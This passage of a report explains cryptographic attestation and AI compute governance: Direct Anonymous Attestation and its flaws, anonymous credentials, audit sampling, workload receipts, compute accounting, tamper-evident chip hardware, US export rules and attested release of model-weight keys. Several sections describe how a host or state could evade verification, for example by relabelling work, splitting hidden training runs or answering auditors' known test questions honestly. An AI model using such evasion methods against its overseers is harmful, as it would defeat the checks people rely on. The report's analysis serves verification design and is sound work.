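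The certifier has the same authority to certify in every row of the table. In the last row, it can also decrypt the model weights, replace them with different ones, encrypt those with the same cipher and certify the result. The client couldn't detect the change from memory, because nobody remembers billions of weights.

If only the client has the key, a notary holding the only copy of a letter can do little with it. A forged letter would decipher to nonsense, so the client could detect it without having kept a copy or hash. But an older letter would decipher correctly. To catch that substitution, the client has to remember something about the latest version, such as its number.

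The client might also leave the key with a bank, with instructions to give it to an heir once the notary certifies the client's death. The notary never holds the key, but it can falsely certify the death, name an accomplice as the heir and so get the letter read. The bank then has a signed death certificate for someone who is still alive, which is good evidence against the notary if anyone asks to see it. If the notary also owns the bank, there may be no independent party holding that evidence.

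### Direct Anonymous Attestation

If the argument about reading is right, a party can hold several certifying roles without being able to learn a secret, as long as the protocol never reveals the secret to it. Cryptographers have worked this out in detail for the identity of the device that produced a signature, which is a smaller secret than a model's weights.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that can sign evidence about the computer it is in. Each chip has a unique endorsement key. Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that if the chip signed everything with this key, anyone could link all of its owner's transactions. If manufacturers instead put the same key in every chip, and an attacker extracted and published it, nobody could tell a real chip from a fake one. The industry's first solution was an intermediary that recognised each chip's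 endorsement key and certified a new key for the chip to use with verifiers. The intermediary knew which chip used each new key, and it could tell the verifier or its records could leak.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Camenisch designed with Ernie Brickell and Liqun Chen, removes this weakness. First, the computer joins a group. It proves to an issuer that it has a genuine chip, picks a secret number f and sends f only in disguised form. In slightly simplified notation, it sends

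U = R^f · S^v′ mod n

where R, S and n come from the issuer's public key and the random number v′ hides f. The issuer chooses a prime e and another random number v″, then uses its private key to find a number A that satisfies

A^e · R^f · S^v = Z mod n, with v = v′ + v″

Z is also part of the issuer's public key. The numbers A, e and v form a credential for f, although the issuer has never seen f.

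To sign something later, the computer picks a new random number r and disguises A:

A′ = A · S^(−r) mod n

This A′ satisfies the same equation when v is replaced by v + er. The computer sends A′ to the verifier with a zero-knowledge proof that shows the computer has the other numbers in the equation without revealing them. Because r is new each time, A′ looks random even to the issuer that computed A. Even if the issuer and the verifier pool their records, they can't match the issuer's A to the verifier's A′.

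*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) sets a strict test for privacy. An adversary that controls the issuer, and has already seen signatures from two devices, must be unable to tell which of the two made a new signature. The guarantees that protect the verifier, such as that every signature comes from a real TPM, assume an honest issuer. A dishonest issuer can vouch for devices that it shouldn't, but if the scheme passes the test, it can't find out which device signed.

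The original scheme failed this test, and it failed when the issuer and the verifier were the same party. Along with each signature, the computer sends a pseudonym

N = ζ^f

so that verifiers can recognise chips whose secret f has leaked. The base ζ can be random or can come from the verifier's name, in which case the verifier can link one device's visits without knowing which device it is. The computer also gives the issuer a pseudonym when it joins, using the issuer's name. The original scheme calculated both bases with the same formula, hash(0, name). If the issuer and the verifier used the same name, the two pseudonyms were identical, and the issuer knew which device had sent the first. Smyth and colleagues note that a shared name is to be expected when one entity does both jobs, and that the device lacks the resources to notice.

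Their repair changes one digit, so that signatures use hash(1, name) while joining still uses hash(0, name). The pseudonyms then differ even when the names match. The automated checker ProVerif took 39 seconds to find the attack and 26 seconds to verify the repaired version. ProVerif assumes the underlying cryptography is perfect, so real implementations could still have flaws. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found that the DAA interfaces in the next generation of chips, TPM 2.0, had severe shortcomings and that the published security proofs were incorrect.

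*Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) fits the scheme to the roles of RFC 9334. When a device joins the group, the issuer is both verifier and relying party, because it judges the device's evidence and decides whether to grant a credential. When the device signs, the issuer is the endorser. The draft states that the issuer and the later verifier gain no advantage in identifying the device by colluding. This holds only if the group is large enough, the issuer uses one key pair for everyone in it, and the evidence is not unique to one device. An AI server with an unusual combination of chips and firmware might produce unique evidence. A later version (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) expired in September 2026 without becoming an RFC.

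The scheme can't keep a device anonymous if the device's own software is corrupted. Camenisch observes that the host computer handles all the chip's communication, so corrupted software can add an identifier to every message. Whoever runs the machine can therefore remove its anonymity, even if they have no role in issuing or checking credentials.

### Credentials checked by their own issuer

Keyed-verification anonymous credentials are a harder test because the issuer and the verifier share a secret key. *Algebraic MACs and Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Chase, Meiklejohn and Zaverucha, 2013) presents them for services that issue credentials and later check them. Such a service can use message authentication codes instead of public-key signatures, which made the new schemes many times faster than Idemix, an older IBM system. As with any shared-secret code, the service can forge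 credentials, but it should not be able to recognise which credential a user is presenting.

Orrù (2024), in *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials*, explains how this works. Take a credential for one hidden attribute m, such as an account number. The service has a secret key with two parts, x₀ and x₁, and the credential is a pair of points in a mathematical group:

U, chosen at random, and V = (x₀ + x₁m)U

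The user could disguise the pair by multiplying both points by a new random number r. The result, U′ = rU and V′ = rV, is still a valid credential for m. But the service knows x₀ and x₁, so it could try each account number in turn until the equation for V′ worked. The user therefore hides V′ and m as well, with two more random numbers a and b:

C = mU′ + aG

W = V′ + bH

G and H are public points. The user sends U′, C and W. The service uses its secret key to compute

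x₀U′ + x₁C − W

For a valid credential, the terms with m cancel, leaving aX − bH, where X = x₁G is public. The user also sends a zero-knowledge proof that they know a, b and m. The service learns that the credential is valid, but the random numbers stop it from testing account numbers or linking two visits.

According to Orrù, the messaging app Signal uses these credentials for its private groups, and the anonymity network Tor uses them to distribute the addresses of its unlisted entry points. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, Apple, 2026) specifies a version that a client can present up to a fixed number of times, with each presentation unlinkable to the others and to the issuing of the credential. The main limitation, according to Bobolz, Heydari Beni and colleagues (2025), is that the credentials work only where the same entity issues and verifies them.

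In the original version, part of the service's public key was compatible with many different secret keys. An adversary with enough computing power to solve a problem that the scheme assumes is hard could use a different secret key for each user, and later recognise users by which key fitted. Orrù's revised version allows only one secret key for each public key. Users still have to make sure that they all have the same public key, because the service could otherwise recognise them by giving each a different one.

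Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) and keyed-verification credentials both keep a secret from a certifier by never giving it the secret in readable form. This works for a device's identity because the verifier can check a device without knowing which one it is. A host needs the weights to run a model, so hiding them from the host also requires protected hardware.

### The chance of being caught

Someone who suspects a certifier of altering objects can check a sample. Suppose it alters a fraction f of all sessions at random, where a session might be one customer's use of a model, and others independently check n sessions. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, so all n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered session is

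P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the certifier alters 1% of sessions and others check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered session. When the fraction of altered sessions, f, is small, it takes roughly 3/f checks to reach 95%, whatever the total number of sessions.

| Fraction altered | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
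| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

So large-scale random alteration is hard to hide. The formula assumes that every check of an altered session finds the alteration. If a check finds it only half the time, the chance of detecting at least one alteration with f = 1% and n = 300 falls to about 78%. The formula also assumes that the certifier can't tell which sessions people will check. A host that recognises an auditor's test questions can answer those honestly and alter the rest.

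The formula fails more badly when the host targets particular customers. Suppose a host has 100 customers with equal numbers of sessions, and alters every session of one customer, a small firm that never checks anything. The host has altered 1% of all sessions, as before. But if the other 99 customers make the 300 checks, the chance of detection is zero, and it stays zero however many checks they make. The chance of detection depends on the fraction altered among the sessions that people might check. The targeted firm could uncover the fraud with a single good check, but it has no particular reason to make one.

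Carsten Rudolph discovered an attack on Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in which the issuer uses a different key to make each user's credential. Any verifier that cooperates with the issuer can then recognise users by their keys. Leung, Chen and Mitchell argue in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that this is impractical against everyone at once. Tracking 100,000 users would take 100,000 issuer keys, and an honest verifier that kept a list of the keys it had seen would soon become suspicious. But tracking one prominent user takes only two keys, one for the target and one for everybody else. An honest verifier might notice that one key is hardly ever used, but the target can't detect the attack.

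Leung and colleagues propose that users report the issuer key behind their credentials to an auditor, who publishes how many users each key has. Users who share a key with only three others, rather than a thousand, have reason to worry that it could single them out. However, the auditor learns every device's endorsement key, though not which signatures the device later makes.

Customers of an attestation service who compare their results could also compare keys and reference values. Anonymity might also help, because a certifier that can't tell whose session it is handling can't target a particular customer, and has to alter sessions at random or leave them alone. But anonymity fails if the session itself identifies the customer, as it probably would when a bank sends its own records to a model.

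## Attesting how AI computing power is used

A regulator or treaty partner checking how someone used their AI chips needs to find out how much computing took place, on which chips, where, for whom, and for what workload. Signed evidence from the hardware helps answer some of these questions far more than others.

A chip can count its operations and sign the total with its own key, which shows both how much computing was done and which chip did it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that NVIDIA's H100 GPU already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. However, NVIDIA built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a host that tries to falsify the count.

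Location is harder, because a host could feed a chip false coordinates. Some proposals measure delay instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The host can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but it can't make the chip look nearer unless it extracts the signing key and uses it on a computer closer to the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

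Hardware is least useful for establishing who the work was for. A chip can record which customer's key came with a job, but not who owns the customer, so a regulator also needs identity checks and company registers. Most of the technical proposals try to prove what the workload was.

### Positive and negative claims

Evidence from the machines that did a training run can support the claim that the run used particular code and data, whatever other machines were doing. To show that no other large run took place, the claimant has to list every chip it has and account for each one throughout the period. If the list leaves out the chips in one building, the claim may be false even though every signature is valid.

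*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), similarly divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For the computing a state declares, inspectors have to confirm that it produced the models and outputs as claimed, and that these have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they have to account for all use of the known data centres and rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so smaller users could stay outside it.

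A registry that tracked each advanced chip from the factory onwards would help to find hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates one as feasible in the near term, since fewer than two dozen plants made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. But some chips have already been smuggled. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If each performed 10^15 operations per second, together they could perform 10^25 operations in about 22 days. EU law uses that amount of training computation as the threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

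### Workload certificates

A workload certificate, or receipt, is a signed record of one stretch of computing. For a training run, it could work like this:

1. The developer deposits hashes of the training code, the data and the starting weights, W₀.
2. The chip measures the code it loads, and the verifier compares the measurement with the deposited hash.
3. At regular intervals, the chip's firmware hashes the current weights. At the end of interval i, the chip signs a receipt:

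   Rᵢ = Sign(sk, H(code) ‖ H(Dᵢ) ‖ H(Wᵢ₋₁) ‖ H(Wᵢ) ‖ nᵢ ‖ tᵢ)

Here sk is the chip's private key, Dᵢ is the data used in the interval, Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the weights before and after it, nᵢ is the number of operations, and tᵢ gives the start and end times.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and the chip's certificate. It also checks that the final weights in each receipt match the starting weights in the next, since a mismatch would mean some training is missing.
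5. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, obtains the weights and data for them, and repeats the computation on machines it trusts.

The last step matters because a hash identifies a file without showing what is in it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the method comes from proof-of-learning, in which a developer logs its weights and data during training so that someone else can replay parts of the run. Shavit later proposed moving the logging into the chips' firmware. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the replay, but he judged them too inefficient at this scale and suggested instead that both sides agree on a neutral computer cluster for the checks.

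The same training step can give slightly different results on different machines, so a verifier who replays it has to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide something within that margin. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. The neutral cluster must also have access to the weights and data, so both sides must be able to secure it physically.

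### An audit that hides the weights and the test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working system for the smaller task of certifying how a finished model performed on a safety test. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the developer could then prepare the model for them. So both send their files to an enclave, a trusted execution environment on a third party's server.

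The enclave starts from a published software image, generates a new key pair, and produces signed evidence that covers the image and the public key. The developer checks this evidence and encrypts the model so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the test code and data, which it and the regulator have already agreed on. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and outputs a single overall score. It then signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

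A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which shuts down if the hash of the model it receives differs from the audited model's hash. Each answer comes with signed evidence linking it to the prompt, the model and the score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can take this evidence to the regulator as a sign that the test missed something.

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers reduced the weights to 4-bit precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (whether users can provoke toxic replies).

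| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Summary similarity score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

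The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the measurements in the table, and would need 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens. Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to about five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

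The compressed model also scored lower than the 16-bit version on MMLU and XSum. If a developer wants to audit a compressed model and sell the full one, an enclave can compress the full model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two. This shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike.

Everyone involved still has to trust the enclave's manufacturer, which in the prototype is also the host. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one of these systems could leak the weights or the test. The public also sees only a hash of the test, so it has to trust the auditor's and the regulator's judgment that the questions were worth asking.

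An audit like this supports a positive claim about one model, but a regulator can't use it to find out how much computing went into that model or whether the developer has a larger, untested one.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work recorded in the receipts with the work that the chips could have done. The verifier takes the number of chips N, their peak speed r and the length of the period T, and calculates their capacity:

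C = N × r × T

It then subtracts the total in the receipts and asks the host to explain the rest.

Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so

C = 10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

If the receipts cover 97% of this, the unexplained remainder is

0.03 × 2.6 × 10^25 ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 operations

This is more than the 5.8 × 10^23 operations that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives for training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022. It is well short of 10^25 operations, which the host would need about 13 months to reach at the same rate. But a host with 100,000 chips and the same 3% gap could reach that total in about 39 days.

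The gap could come from 300 chips that never issued a receipt, which an inspector with a full list of chips would notice quickly. It could also come from 43 unreported minutes a day on every chip, which might pass for repairs and restarts. A host could also split the hidden work into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis in which BLOOM's training is disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

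Real chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. If an honest training run reaches 40% of peak speed, receipts that count operations leave 60% of the capacity unexplained. The verifier then has to estimate how efficient the run should have been, and an error of one percentage point equals 2.6 × 10^23 operations, nearly half as many as BLOOM's training used. If the receipts instead counted the time each chip was assigned to a job, the waiting would not appear as a gap, but a host could run hidden work while the declared job waited. Baker and colleagues list estimating efficiency, and the power use that should go with it, among the problems that need research.

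### What a host could omit or relabel

If the host writes and signs the receipts itself, it could leave 300 chips off the list or describe them as spares. It could also report an hour of training as maintenance, record a training run as a climate simulation, or put a banned customer's job under a permitted customer's name.

Receipts that account for all of the chips' time would not be evidence of compliance, because the host could overstate how much time its declared work took. If a declared run used 80% of the chips' time, the host could write receipts for 90% and use the difference for something else.

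Power meters could reveal that supposedly idle chips were working, but they are imprecise. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If 10,000 newer chips draw one kilowatt each, they use 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and a run like BLOOM's would add only 1.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Software that also monitors network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a host trying to disguise its work.

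The host has fewer ways to misreport if the chips sign the receipts with keys the host can't use at will. It can't change the code hash or the operation count, so to overstate a job it would have to make the chips do useless work, which leaves less time for the hidden job. It can still withhold receipts, although numbering them in sequence would expose the gaps.

### Who could issue and check the receipts

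Each party that might certify computing use sees a different part of the picture.

| Party | What it is well placed to know | What it could miss or falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The code, data and purpose of its own runs | It could leave out a run, and it can't see what other customers do. |
| Host | Every machine in its buildings, with billing and power records | It could omit or relabel work, and it can't see work at other hosts. |
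| Chip maker | How many chips it sold and which keys they contain | It could certify false keys, and it may lose track of chips after the sale. |
| National regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand or inspect | It has little reach abroad and may protect its own country's companies. |
| Rival state | Its own intelligence and whatever access the other state allows | It could make false accusations or use inspections to spy. |

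A national regulator could combine these sources fairly well. It could check chip-signed receipts itself, compare them with the host's billing records, and punish a company that lied. The chip maker might want to protect a large customer, but it would risk prosecution in its home country.

Trusting the chip maker is a much bigger problem between rival states. Suppose China has to decide whether to trust receipts from American chips in an American data centre. An American company certified the keys, and the US government might secretly order it to certify extra ones or to supply firmware that undercounts. If the same chips are in China, American inspectors have more reason to trust the maker, but China can take the chips apart in a state laboratory.

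*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible for even a state to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, whereas a back door added during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run. It therefore recommends hardware on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, rather than demanding tamper-proof chips.

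### Hardware that rival states might accept

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, meant to take the place of an inspector whom all sides trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could read everything going into and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

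The guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages to add up their records and sign a claim about a training run across many chips. An inspector might learn that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without learning the exact number. The processors could also support a claim that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. To extend that claim to a whole country, inspectors would need to know that the set included all of the country's chips.

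Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of every party. The devices could just report, or they could enforce rules, such as by refusing to run a large job without a valid licence. They might stop working unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. Whoever approves these updates could weaken every device at once. The proposal allows for various controllers, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, but rivals would probably be reassured only by a group that includes them.

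Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and use simpler rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Baker and colleagues would rather not depend on any one device. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in its full form verify compliance largely independently of the others:

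- security features built into the AI chips, which offer the most detailed view but require trust in the supplier
- network taps, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure things such as power use, combined with replays of declared work on trusted machines
- whistleblower programmes for staff
- interviews with staff
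- ordinary intelligence work by each state

A secret order to a chip maker might corrupt the built-in features, but it wouldn't change the reading on a power meter that the other side had inspected. The taps and sensors could also work with existing chips, although the strongest taps would need new hardware next to the chip. Staff may know about a data centre that is missing from every inventory. The effectiveness of the last three layers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and Baker and colleagues call it unclear.

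### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, consider the staff-based layers the closest to ready. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure advance substantially. For example, inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the published design. They also need a way to establish from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared workload.

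*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and reaches a similar conclusion. It lists cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections as deployable now. It lists identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries and locating chips by how quickly they reply as near-term. Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of training, flexHEGs and workload attestation strong enough for regulators still need research. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. The tools a treaty would need most are therefore among the least mature.

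These ratings mostly concern training, but developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same four-point scale to 20 ways of governing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, though that technology may not be good enough for a regulator. None of the 20 is adequate when a capable state is running the model and wants to cheat. A second rater checked a random sample of seven, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

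### What current rules require

Current law relies mainly on declarations, records and what companies know about their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK had relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical means of checking them.

The newest US rule concerns remote use of computing power. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, concluded that they did not cover computing capacity sold through the cloud. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't have imported without a licence. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

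The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The requirement also applies if someone later transfers the chips or changes their use. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face future export restrictions.

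Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. The host in the earlier example would cross it by renting just over 7.5% of its capacity to a Chinese company. Because the threshold applies to capacity rather than work done, a regulator could check it without counting operations.

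| US measure | What it controls | What the authorities rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of January 2026 | Sales of NVIDIA's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau | Certifications, third-party testing and checks on customers |
| Guidance of May 2026 | Sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in embargoed countries or Macau | The location of the company's headquarters |
| Rule of November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve such companies remotely | The exporter's knowledge of the data centre's customers |

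Under the January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US reviews these sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The importer must screen its own customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists testing by a third party in the US. This is a technical check, but it happens before the chips leave the country, so it can't show who uses them afterwards.

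Individual deals can add further conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US government has applied stricter customer checks country by country or case by case.

Better chips would only partly help to enforce these rules. A host could use attestation to show how many chips it had assigned to each customer. But according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a subsidiary needs a licence because of where its parent company is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary operates, and no measurement of a server can establish where the parent is headquartered. Even the Chip Security Act might not require chips to sign anything, since the bill also allows physical audits.

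## Controlling model weights by releasing keys to attested machines

A developer can send encrypted weights to another company's data centre and withhold the decryption key until a machine there passes attestation. Suppose a bank licenses a model this way and runs it on a host's servers. The bank wants to know that the files came from the developer (provenance). The developer wants to decide which machine may decrypt them now (authorisation) and to be able to withdraw that permission later (custody over time).

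A signature can show where a model came from. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a format that lists a hash of every file in a model and puts one signature over the list. If someone changes a file, verification fails. But a stolen copy still passes, so the developer needs something else to control who can use the files.

The usual way to control model weights is to control the key that decrypts them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's argument that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. A developer that controls the key can refuse to release it again, but this doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted and saved.

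### How a machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for running a model on a host that can't read it. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. In this design and others like it, a key broker (the service that releases decryption keys) deals with each machine roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights W with a key k and entrusts k to the broker. The encrypted file

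   c = Enc(k, W)

   can sit on the host's ordinary storage, since nobody can read it without k.
2. The host starts the serving software, which runs the model, inside a trusted execution environment. The software generates a temporary key pair. The private half, tsk, never leaves protected memory. The public half, tpk, is the transport key.
3. The broker sends the machine a single-use challenge, n.
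4. The processor signs evidence covering its measurements m, the challenge and the transport key:

   E = Sign(ak, m ‖ H(n ‖ tpk))

   Here ak is the machine's attestation key. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU signs its own report for the same challenge.
5. The broker verifies the evidence, including whether the challenge is the one it just sent, and looks for the measurements on its list of approved software.
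6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of tsk can open it:

   s = Seal(tpk, k)

   The serving software opens s, decrypts the weights and loads them.

Many key services also use envelope encryption. The weights are encrypted with their own key, and a copy of that key, encrypted with the service's master key, accompanies them. The machine sends this encrypted key to the service, which decrypts it, re-encrypts it with the transport key and returns it. The master key never leaves the service, but whoever controls the service still controls access to the weights.

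NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version that divides the checking among several services. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which gets the expected measurements from a separate reference value service. For specialised hardware, the attestation service can delegate the check to NVIDIA's or Intel's verifier. A machine that passes receives a token and uses it to request the key. NVIDIA's verifier never handles the key, but if it wrongly approves a machine, that machine could still get the key.

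The measurements also have to cover the right software. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own system, explains that two programs on the same server can produce identical attestations, because the hardware measured the server before either program started. Either program could then fetch the other's key. Many data centres use Kubernetes to distribute programs across servers in packages called containers, but the company couldn't rely on it to identify the programs, since a dishonest host could make its control software report false information. Its system therefore works out each program's identity inside the protected area and ties it to the attestation. A program with a different container image, or the same image with different start-up options, gets the encrypted files but not the key.

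### Why the broker seals the key to a transport key

A fresh challenge shows that the evidence is recent, but not which machine will receive the key. Suppose the host has a genuine confidential server, G, and an ordinary server, X, whose memory it can read. X requests the key from the broker and receives a challenge. The host passes the challenge to G, which is running the approved software and returns valid evidence. X then forwards this evidence to the broker.

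The chip is real, the software is on the list and the challenge is seconds old, so the broker finds nothing wrong. If the broker sends k back over the connection, the host can read k on X and decrypt the weights. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the encrypted connection would end at X.

The broker defeats this relay by sealing k to G's transport key, whose hash is in G's signed evidence. X receives the sealed message but can't open it. If the host substitutes its own transport key, that key won't match the hash. The host also can't get G to sign for X's key, provided that the approved software only uses keys it generated itself. Software modified to accept an outside key would have a different measurement.

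Engineers call this technique channel binding because it ties the evidence to the channel that carries the secret. It assumes that the attestation key, ak, is still inside the chip. A host that has extracted ak can sign an approved measurement together with any transport key, on any computer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

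### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for recording the conditions under which a broker may release a model's key. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from OPAQUE. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and Pogorelec's trade-press article takes its account of the hardware tests from the company. The specification is still a developer preview.

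Each manifest identifies a set of weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software, and states what evidence the machine must supply. Two parties sign it: the builder, meaning the developer, and the custodian, which runs the key-release service. If M is the manifest, its signatures are

σ₁ = Sign(builder's key, M)

σ₂ = Sign(custodian's key, M)

If M accepts two builds of the serving software and either the custodian or the builder adds a third, the other's signature no longer matches.

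Valid signatures aren't enough, because a dishonest host could write its own manifest, list a modified program that leaks the weights, and sign it with two keys it has just created. The broker's operator therefore pins the agreed manifest by storing its identity in advance, and the broker rejects any other. This should also stop a host from reusing an old manifest that allowed software with a known flaw, as long as the operator keeps the pin up to date.

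The joint signatures help if someone steals one party's signing key or if one side edits the policy carelessly, and they leave both sides with a record of what they agreed. They offer less protection against a dishonest custodian, which runs the broker and could pin a different manifest or hand over the key without any manifest. Siddique says the format "protects the model from the customer", but the developer may also need protection from the custodian.

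### What OPAQUE has tested

The public example creates a manifest, signs it with both keys, pins it and then makes two requests. The first contains an approved measurement, so the broker releases the key. The second contains a changed measurement, and the broker refuses because that measurement isn't on the accepted list.

The broker and the machine in this example are parts of one ordinary Python program, which makes up the evidence, uses a placeholder for the key, and loads no weights. Siddique acknowledges in the article for the Agentic AI Foundation that the example doesn't demonstrate hardware confidentiality or the sealing of the key. The example shows that the broker correctly compares a measurement with a list, which is probably the easiest part of the system to get right.

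OPAQUE also publishes 91 conformance cases at four levels, and its own software passes all of them.

| Level | Cases | Probable subject |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | Signatures on the manifest |
| Second | 37 | Conditions for releasing the key |
| Third | 12 | Custody while the model is running |
| Fourth | 10 | Lineage of models derived from the original |

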